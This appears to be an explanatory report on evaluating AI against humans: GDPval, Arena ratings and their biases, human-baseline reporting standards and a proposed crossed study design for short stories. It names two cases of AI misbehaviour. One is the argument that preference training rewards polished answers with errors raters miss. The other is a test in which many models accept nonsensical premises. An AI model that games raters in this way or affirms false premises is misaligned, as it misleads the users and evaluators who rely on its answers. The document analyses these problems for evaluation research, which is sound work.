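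These ratings put GPT-5.6 Sol well above GPT-5.5, which suggests that it would also do better against professionals. But they only compare models with each other, so they can't show how often it would win. Newer models don't always rate higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on the firm's tests of business workflows and professional documents. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have lost points by stopping sooner.

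### What a score above 50% supports

A parity score above 50% means that graders from the occupation preferred the model's work to an experienced peer's more often than the reverse. This is good evidence about clearly specified tasks that one person can finish at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

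The researchers also gave the models all the necessary context in a single request, which real clients and managers seldom do. When they cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5's results got worse. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI stresses that its models are not replacing entire jobs.

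A win share also doesn't show how bad the losses are. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GDPval counts such a failure the same as losing because a report was slightly less detailed. Even if a model wins most comparisons, a hospital could reasonably reject it because of the few it loses.

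For an employer, a model can be useful well below 50%, though by less than its speed suggests. GPT-5 produced deliverables 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But somebody has to check the result, which took graders 109 minutes, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that this happens whenever the model fails to win, which for GPT-5 was 61% of the time:

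expected time = 4 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

The professional then finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would take longer than working alone. The calculation sets a strict standard for the models, since a deliverable that loses narrowly may still be usable. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes and assumes that the professional's own version is always acceptable.

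Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven across the economy. Their rival benchmark covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity and omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's wider range of occupations is better suited to a claim about professionals in general.

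Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather context for itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, found that none of six models reached the standard for an employee.

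Epoch's 65% is the share of criteria met, while GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the share of comparisons won or tied, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Epoch is also a single organisation with its own standard for good work. Both results can be true, because a model can beat one professional's version of a well-defined document and still fall short of what an employer needs when the instructions are incomplete. The professional's version might have fallen short too, since GDPval's graders compare the deliverables without having to judge whether either is good enough to use.

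## What preference votes between models can and cannot show

GDPval's graders compare AI models' work with a professional's. Public voting websites collect far more judgements, much faster, but their voters compare answers from two AI models. The best-known site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026.

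### How votes become ratings

On Arena, a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a public rating, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

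Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site turns votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying each strength by 400 ÷ ln 10, the conversion in *JudgeArena* (2026), gives ratings (*R*) on a scale like the one chess players use:

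P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

For a model rated 100 points above its opponent, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 ÷ 1.562, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Expected win share of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% |
| 15 points | 52% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The top-ranked models have similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, listed Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026 with 1,507 points, and all of the top ten had more than 1,492. The leader would therefore be preferred to the tenth-placed model only about 52% of the time.

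The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. Actual votes may differ, for example if C is good at the poems that A writes badly. The rating is then a compromise across all the requests people made.

### Why no rating means "better than humans"

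The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives Arena ratings of 1,224 for GPT-3.5 and 1,314 for a version of GPT-4, a gap of 90 points, which corresponds to a 63% win share for GPT-4. Adding 1,000 to every Arena rating would leave that gap unchanged, and the new ratings would fit the votes equally well. The operator of a leaderboard therefore has to choose a reference point. On a rival leaderboard, the data company Scale AI sets the rating of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, to 1,000 (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

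When voters compare models only with each other, the same votes could come from models that all write worse than a typical office worker or from models that all write better than any novelist. A 100-point rise in the top rating over a year is evidence that new models beat old ones, but no rise, however large, can show that they have overtaken people.

Ratings of this kind can change even when a model's work doesn't. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a story-writing test that used grades from 0 to 10 before switching to ratings relative to the other models in the pool. Epoch AI stopped updating its record of the test because such ratings have "no stable correspondence to an absolute level of performance".

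The "both are bad" button records whether voters found either answer good enough, but their standard for "good enough" can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

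Models improved a great deal over the same period. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of 220 points. Yet across the whole site, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end, so tracking those votes alone would have missed the improvement.

Harder questions might explain some of the rise. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, but they had only labels for these, not the text of the questions or answers. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, though they identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

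### Putting people in the pool

Human-written answers could give the scale a fixed point. Researchers would collect them for a set of real requests, mix them with the models' answers, and treat the human writers as one more competitor. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the human answers win 40% of decisive votes against a model rated 1,400. Their rating is then:

1,400 + 400 × log₁₀(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1,330

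A model rated 1,507 should beat these writers 73% of the time. If better writers won 70% of their comparisons against the same 1,400-point model, their rating would be 1,547, and the 1,507-point model should lose to them slightly more often than it wins. Each group of writers therefore needs its own rating on the leaderboard, and its members should be compared directly with several models in case one rating doesn't predict their results against all of them.

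Blinding would be harder if some answers came from humans. Voters currently know that both answers come from AI, so any dislike of AI applies to both and largely cancels out. If some answers might be human, voters would have a reason to look for them. A person also can't answer a stranger's question in a few seconds, so the site would have to use stored requests or delay the AI's answer. A delay could also affect votes, because Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load.

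Models are easier to compare with people when the work has known correct answers. *CodeElo* (2025) rates models on the same scale as human contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest website. A rating of 1,507 on Codeforces is higher than that of about 86% of human contestants, but the same rating on Arena can't be converted to a human percentile.

### Who votes, and on which questions

Anyone can vote on Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers. Scale AI verifies its own users before they can vote, and it publishes more detail about them. In September 2025, 89% had a college degree, their median age was 31, and about 60% had voted three times or fewer. These voters are educated laypeople on most subjects and a poor sample of the general public.

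In November 2025 Arena added an "Expert" leaderboard, but "expert" describes the questions, not the voters. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, an AI model labels 5.5% of requests as showing expert-level reasoning. Another AI model sorts requests into 23 occupational fields, eight of which have their own leaderboards. The "Medicine and Healthcare" ranking therefore covers votes on medical questions, and the voter may be a doctor, a student or a patient. One request tagged as expert asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory. A student who has just met the theorem could easily have typed that, and would not know enough to find a mistake in the proof.

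The Expert leaderboard separates models more clearly. With equal numbers of votes, the top thirty models spanned 84 points on expert questions and 56 on all questions, so the first would beat the thirtieth 62% of the time instead of 58%. The order also changes. In Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 models gained 69 points on expert questions and Google's open Gemma models lost 48. LMArena says its expert ranking largely matches the order of models on GDPval. That is useful support for the order, but it doesn't show how the models compare with professionals, since two tests can rank models identically whether all of them are better or worse than professionals.

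Do voters at least agree with experts? Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-judge votes on GPT-4 Turbo against two much weaker models, checking facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers call this high agreement, but nearly everyone was picking GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and one expert 89.4%. If there were no ties, chance alone would produce agreement of:

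0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.75

The actual figure for that pair of raters was 73%. The same calculation for all four pairings of voters and experts gives kappas from about −0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.2 and 0.5 between the experts. Kappa can be low even when raters often agree if choices are this lopsided, and ties would lower the chance level, so voters weren't necessarily guessing. But we can learn little from the high percentages about close contests between leading models.

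Surge AI, which sells expert ratings and so has an interest in the result, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Choosing between two answers at random would produce about 50% disagreement. Either the voters chose almost at random or, more plausibly, many of the answers were close in quality and Surge AI judged them by different criteria than the voters did.

### Correcting for length and formatting

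Voters prefer longer answers. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

In August 2024 Arena's researchers introduced a correction that they call style control. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it, they add the difference in length to the formula as if it were another competitor:

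log-odds that A wins = ξ_A − ξ_B + γ × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The votes are used to estimate both the models' strengths and γ, the effect of length. Headings, bold text and lists get similar terms, but length has the largest effect. Suppose model A always writes twice as much as model B and wins 60% of their contests, which is a log-odds of 0.4. The length term is (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.33. If γ is 1.2, length contributes 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.4, which is A's whole advantage, so the corrected ratings of A and B are equal.

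GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's corrections in 2025, which also covered loading time, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Arena later extended its analysis to emojis and emotional tone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The ratings now adjust for both biases.

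Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better because of what it adds, such as the steps of a calculation. The correction would then remove some real quality along with the padding. An experiment could separate quality from padding by randomly showing voters long or short versions of the same answer. Until then, the uncorrected rating is the better guide to what users will pick, and the corrected one is a rough estimate of what they would pick if all the answers looked alike.

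### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a handful of companies had privately tested many versions this way, 27 in one case, and published only the best score.

With 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, chance typically moves a model's rating by about 11 points. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and keeps the highest score, that score will be about 22 points too high on average, or twice the typical error. The ten leading models in September 2026 were within 15 points of each other.

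Arena replied that the advantage was smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8% as the paper reported, because the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. It disputed the paper's 112% improvement from training on Arena data as well, noting that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of live votes.

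Arena's argument about lucky scores is sound as long as readers wait for the new votes. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. However, Arena assumed in its calculation that all the versions were equally good, which critics consider unrealistic, according to The Decoder. If the versions really differ, the company that tests the most will find the one that voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. But it is a benefit only if the version that wins votes is also better in other ways.

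Arena did not adopt the critics' proposal to keep every tested version visible. Its current rules still let a company test several versions privately, and Arena shares the results and conversations with that company. Arena also sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from these evaluations at $100 million. Selling to the labs it ranks is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Arena has changed anyone's ranking.

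Tuning a model for human preference can raise its rank, as Meta's Llama 4 shows. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena's ranking that differed from the public release. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, the model used bullet points, bold text and emojis when asked for the time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released version was "further down" the ranking because it had no such tuning.

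### How a panel's taste gets into a model

Developers outside Meta also train on preferences, usually less crudely. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second AI model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers earn higher rewards. *LitBench*, which does the predicting step for stories, trains its reward model by making this quantity as small as possible:

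loss = −log σ(reward of chosen story − reward of rejected story)

Here σ is the logistic function, so this is the Bradley-Terry formula again with rewards in place of strengths. Rewards are therefore relative too, and a reward alone doesn't show whether a text is as good as a human writer's.

The choice of raters can reverse what the model learns. Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers, for instance, preferred the prompted AI's excerpts, while their experts preferred the human ones. If a panel chooses one kind of writing with probability *p*, the difference in reward that fits its choices best is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

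| Whose choices train the reward model | AI win share | Reward for AI style minus human style |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 57% | +0.28 |
| Experts | 27% | −0.99 |
| All judgements pooled | 53% | +0.12 |
| Both panels weighted equally | 42% | −0.32 |

A model trained on the pooled choices would move towards the AI style, but the same choices would move it away from that style if the developer weighted each panel equally.

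Training can also turn a slight majority preference into a nearly uniform style. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one style over another by e^(reward difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts out using each style half the time, the reward difference is the lay readers' 0.28 and β is 0.1, the odds become e^2.8, or about 16 to one. The model then writes in the favoured style 94% of the time, although the readers chose the other style 43% of the time. Real training is less tidy, but the calculation shows how a model could lose variety without any rater asking for less.

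Better methods of learning preferences still depend on the raters. *UniCreative* (2026), a system for training models to write creatively, uses a reward model that compares two texts instead of scoring each alone, partly to stop the model being trained from earning rewards through length alone. This helps when the reward model overestimates how much raters value length. If the raters do prefer longer stories, an accurate reward model will still reward them.

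A developer could pay experts instead, and the model would then learn those experts' taste. At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts, 100,000 comparisons would cost $750,000, which a large AI company can afford.

### When voters cannot check the answer

A vote about a tax rule can be mistaken in a way that a vote about which poem someone enjoyed can't. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters' choices between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B imply a gap of about 254 rating points, while the choices of experts, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison, imply a gap of 329 to 370.

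More votes don't fix this. Suppose that one answer is correct but plain and the other is polished but wrong. Voters who can spot the error always choose the correct answer, and the rest choose it 35% of the time. If a share *q* of voters can spot the error, the correct answer's win share is:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.35

Suppose voters choose between a correct answer and a more polished one that contains an error. Everyone who spots the error votes for the correct answer, as do 35% of those who miss it. The correct answer then wins a majority only if more than about 23% of voters spot the error. If 10% spot it, the correct answer gets 41.5% of the votes, and adding a million voters would only make that figure more precise. As models improve, fewer people are likely to notice their remaining mistakes, so the share who spot errors may fall just as the differences between models become harder to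 see. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favor polished answers with errors that most voters miss.

Long texts cause a similar problem, because finding a flaw takes patience even when it takes no expertise. Surge AI describes AI stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, though there was no chair in the scene. Its own writing leaderboard uses professional writers who read more slowly. In 2026 they gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,118 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 1,075, but this leaderboard also compares only models, so even professional judges' ratings can't show whether AI writing beats human writing.

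Voters may find it even harder to judge answers to flawed questions. Arena describes a test called BullshitBench, in which more than 80 models were given questions built on nonsensical premises. The share of responses that clearly objected to the premise ranged from 2% to 91% across models. A voter who believes the premise could easily prefer a confident, detailed answer that accepts it to one that corrects it.

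Arena no longer relies on votes alone for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps that users rarely inspect. The agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026 also counts user behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent makes and how often they have to correct it. Another measure tracks failed computer commands. Arena first identified these failures with simple rules, but the rules flagged some correct tests and missed some hidden errors, so in October it switched to an AI judge and changed how it calculated the score. Many models' scores on that measure shifted, although the agents' work was the same.

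## Designing and wording a comparison that supports its claim

To support the claim that AI beats people, a test needs a human baseline, meaning a human result to compare with the AI's. Weak baselines made AI look superhuman even before ChatGPT.

### What published standards ask for

By 2023 the best AI systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues found that, on almost every task, people had answered only a small part of the test. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4 on the full set. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than the system's 3.4-point lead.

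Low pay may have hurt the human scores too. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. On another, for which the pay is unknown, people chose the wrong one of two answers 18.2% of the time. Some of the official answers were also wrong or ambiguous. A system can learn the answer key's quirks from its training examples, but a person who reasons correctly can be marked wrong on those questions.

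In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of more recent models. They argue that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, and offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. Their recommendations include calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs, because small samples are a frequent problem.

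McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 reporting criteria for the model reports that AI companies publish with new models. The criteria apply to tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but the items on human baselines would suit almost any subject. A report should give:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
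- their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test
- the time, tools and incentives they had.

Under STREAM, a company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. The paper's sample answer describes a baseline of 15 scientists with doctorates, who have eight hours and internet access but no AI tools. They are paid $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can meet it with a poor baseline as long as readers can see the baseline's flaws.

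Companies followed these items unevenly in 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard. Google's report gave no human expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the scores were not fully comparable.

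The evidence for 2026 is less direct. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. With gaps this common, it is unlikely that most 2026 model reports meet the standards in full. But the audit did not examine human baselines separately, so it can't show how many reports meet the items on them. One prominent 2026 result, OpenAI's GDPval score for GPT-5.5, clearly falls short of STREAM's items on grading because OpenAI published it without saying who or what had graded the work.

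These standards suit tests with correct answers better than they suit stories. STREAM's checklist covers who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. It has no separate item for what graders knew or guessed about the source, although this can change which story wins.

### A crossed design for short stories

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model writes better short stories than people do. In a crossed design, they test every combination of human writer group, rater panel and source label.

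The researchers start with sixty one-line briefs. For each brief, one amateur, one professional and the model each write a complete story of up to 450 words. No person writes more than one story, so the study samples sixty amateurs and sixty professionals. Both groups get the same pay and deadline and may not use AI. The researchers keep the model's first answer to each brief and record the model's version, instructions and settings. They then pair each AI story with each of the two human stories from the same brief, which gives 120 pairs.

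The raters are 360 lay readers who have bought fiction in the past year and 54 fiction editors. The researchers randomly assign each rater to see no labels, true labels or reversed labels throughout. Each lay reader judges ten pairs and each editor twenty, all from different briefs, so nobody reads the same AI story twice. Every pair gets ten judgements from lay readers and three from editors under each label condition, making 4,680 judgements across all pairs and conditions. The question is always "Which is the better story?"

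After the last pair, the researchers ask the raters who saw no labels to say who they think wrote the stories. They then mention AI for the first time, ask these raters to guess the source of each story, and calculate the blinding index. They ask the raters who saw labels whether they believed them.

These invented results show the AI's win share in each of the twelve combinations:

| Human writers | Raters | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
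|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Lay readers | 70% | 63% | 77% |
| Professionals | Lay readers | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Amateurs | Editors | 57% | 51% | 62% |
| Professionals | Editors | 30% | 25% | 36% |

Each question has its own comparison:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Do lay readers prefer the model's text to professionals'? | Lay readers, professionals, no labels: 58% |
| Would editors agree? | Editors, professionals, no labels: 30% |
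| How much harder are professionals to beat than amateurs? | The two unlabelled results from the same panel: 12 points for lay readers, 27 for editors |
| How would lay readers choose between openly credited stories? | Lay readers, true labels: 63% against amateurs, 51% against professionals |
| How much does the label matter? | Reversed minus true labels: 14 points for lay readers, 11 for editors |

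If one team had tested only amateurs' stories on lay readers and another only professionals' stories on editors, they would have reported 70% and 30%. As with the studies that Marco and colleagues compared, readers couldn't have separated the effect of the writers from that of the raters. Even the full table gives no single figure for the effect of the writers, because switching from amateurs to professionals lowers the AI's percentage more than twice as much with editors as with lay readers.

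With twelve results to choose from, a company could truthfully advertise that readers picked its model's stories 77% of the time. The researchers should therefore name their main comparison before collecting data and publish all twelve results. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they decided this in advance. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave concrete conditions of this kind.

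### Modelling stories and raters together

The 600 judgements behind the lay readers' 58% are not independent. Ten people judge each pair, and each person judges several pairs. A standard way to allow for this is a regression with a separate term for each pair and each rater:

log-odds that rater *j* picks the AI story in pair *i* = effect of writers, panel and label + pair *i* + rater *j*

The pair term allows for an AI story that happens to face a weak opponent. The rater term allows for a reader who generally likes the model's style. To see what these terms do to the margin of error, we can approximate the uncertainty in a win share:

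variance = (pair variance ÷ pairs) + (rater variance ÷ raters) + (remaining variance ÷ judgements)

Suppose the AI's true win share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and between raters with one of 10. The first two variances are then 0.04 and 0.01. A choice between two options has a variance of about 0.25 when the split is close to even, which leaves 0.20. For lay readers comparing the AI with professionals:

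0.04 ÷ 60 + 0.01 ÷ 120 + 0.20 ÷ 600 = 0.0011

The standard error is 0.033, so the 95% margin is about 6.5 points. Treating all 600 judgements as independent would give a margin of 4 points. The interval around 58% is still above an even split, but its lower end is about 51.5% rather than 54%. The margin for the editors is 9.5 points.

Label effects are easier to measure because the same pairs appear under every label, so differences between pairs largely cancel out. The lay readers' 14-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points. The editors' 11-point gap would be uncertain for professionals' stories alone, where the margin would be 11.3 points. Combining both groups of writers would cut the margin to 9.2 points and make the gap clear.

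### When to hide the source and when to show it

Blind rating is the right test of a model's ability because it measures the quality of the text without the effect of a label. A magazine that judges anonymous submissions needs this result, and so does a researcher tracking whether models are getting better at fiction. If raters often guess the source, their ratings reflect both the text and the label, and the researchers should say so.

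Telling raters the source is the right way to test how the public will receive work openly credited to AI. In the invented example, a publisher who saw only the 58% from blind rating might expect readers to favour an AI collection over a professional's. If the cover names the source, the forecast is an even split.

In the European Union, the law partly determines which of these situations readers are in. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The marks don't have to be visible to readers. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

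The duty to label AI output visibly is a separate one, and for text it is narrow. It covers AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission (2026), in its July guidelines on Article 50, gives "AI-generated fantasy novels" as an example of text outside this duty. A self-published AI book about climate change that no competent person has reviewed does need a label. A spelling check doesn't count as review, because the reviewer must at least check the facts. A large company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are a first interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the article differently.

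Article 50 therefore doesn't require an EU publisher to tell readers that an AI wrote a novel. If the publisher says nothing, most readers will probably assume that a person wrote it, so a blind test with unsuspecting raters better predicts their reactions. But Article 50 does require that people know when they are dealing with an AI chatbot. For an emotional-support chatbot, GPT-4's 62% win share against crisis-line responders when raters were shown the source is therefore more relevant than its 74% in the blind test.

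### Two headlines rewritten

An accurate sentence about a comparison names the model, the comparison class, the raters and the label condition. Smithsonian Magazine's "ChatGPT or Shakespeare? Readers Couldn't Tell the Difference" names a product but no version, and one of the ten poets in the study. A fuller sentence would be:

> People who seldom read poetry were right 46.6% of the time when they guessed whether ChatGPT 3.5 or a famous poet had written an unlabelled poem.

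The University of Michigan School of Information used the headline "When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it" for the study of fine-tuned models. It doesn't say what the experts preferred the AI to, so a reader could easily assume it was the author's own writing. The result was narrower:

In blind comparisons, creative-writing students and graduates chose passages by a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on an acclaimed author's books over their peers' imitations of that author 58% of the time.

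These are too long for a headline, but a headline can be accurate with less detail. "Trained writers narrowly prefer fine-tuned GPT-4o to their peers' imitations of famous authors" is 13 words long, and the first sentence of the article can give the label condition.

### Does the full design cost too much?

At the rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, the short-story study is affordable for a university department:

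| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 120 human stories at $75 each | $9,000 |
| 1,080 editors' judgements at $7.50 each | $8,100 |
| 3,600 lay judgements, five minutes each at $15 an hour | $4,500 |
| Total | $21,600 |

This leaves out recruitment fees and the researchers' own time. For comparison, the 15 scientists in STREAM's sample answer would cost $24,000 before bonuses. Testing another model would cost $12,600 if the researchers kept the human stories out of AI training data and reused them. Leaving out the reversed labels would save another third, but the researchers could then estimate the label effect only by comparing true labels with no labels. That comparison would understate the effect if raters guessed the source.

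The objection is stronger for professional documents. GDPval's tasks take about seven hours each, so 120 new human deliverables would take about 840 hours, and 1,080 expert comparisons would take more than 1,080 hours. But the total is close to the roughly 2,000 hours that experts need to grade a single model on GDPval.

A team with less money can make a narrower claim. Testing the model only against professionals, with lay readers and no source labels, would cost about $5,250 for the same sixty pairs. That would be enough to support a claim about lay readers' blind preferences, but not about editors or how a book openly credited to AI would sell.

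### Testing people and AI together

A more basic objection is that people increasingly work with AI, so contests between the two are the wrong test. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests can be more realistic, measure helpfulness directly and steer developers towards tools that assist workers instead of replacing them.

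Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that the best model working alone may not make the best partner. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. Chen and Chan (2024) studied creative work and found that non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them, because they stayed too close to its version.

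These are good reasons to test teams, but standalone tests are still necessary. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep them and say they measure something different. They propose cheap standalone tests for screening, simulated partners for quick experiments, and real participants for systems close to release. They also cite LMArena as evidence that large-scale human testing is practical, but it is a weak precedent because voters there only choose between finished answers, which takes far less time than writing a story with an AI.

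A test of human-AI teams also needs results for people alone and AI alone to show what each contributes. If professionals working with the model beat professionals working alone in 65% of comparisons, and the model's unaided stories also beat them in 65%, the human partner may be adding nothing. Kulveit and colleagues outline a programming study that would include people alone, AI alone and two kinds of teamwork. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, already compares people, AI and the two together.

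The short-story design could include human-AI teams by asking the sixty professionals to write another story with the model's help, with half of them writing the assisted story first. The researchers would need to record each writer's experience with AI, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a particularly important source of variation. They would also need a label for joint work. Raj and colleagues' readers penalised stories labelled AI-assisted about as much as those labelled AI-written, so a team could win the blind test but lose its lead once readers knew it had used AI.
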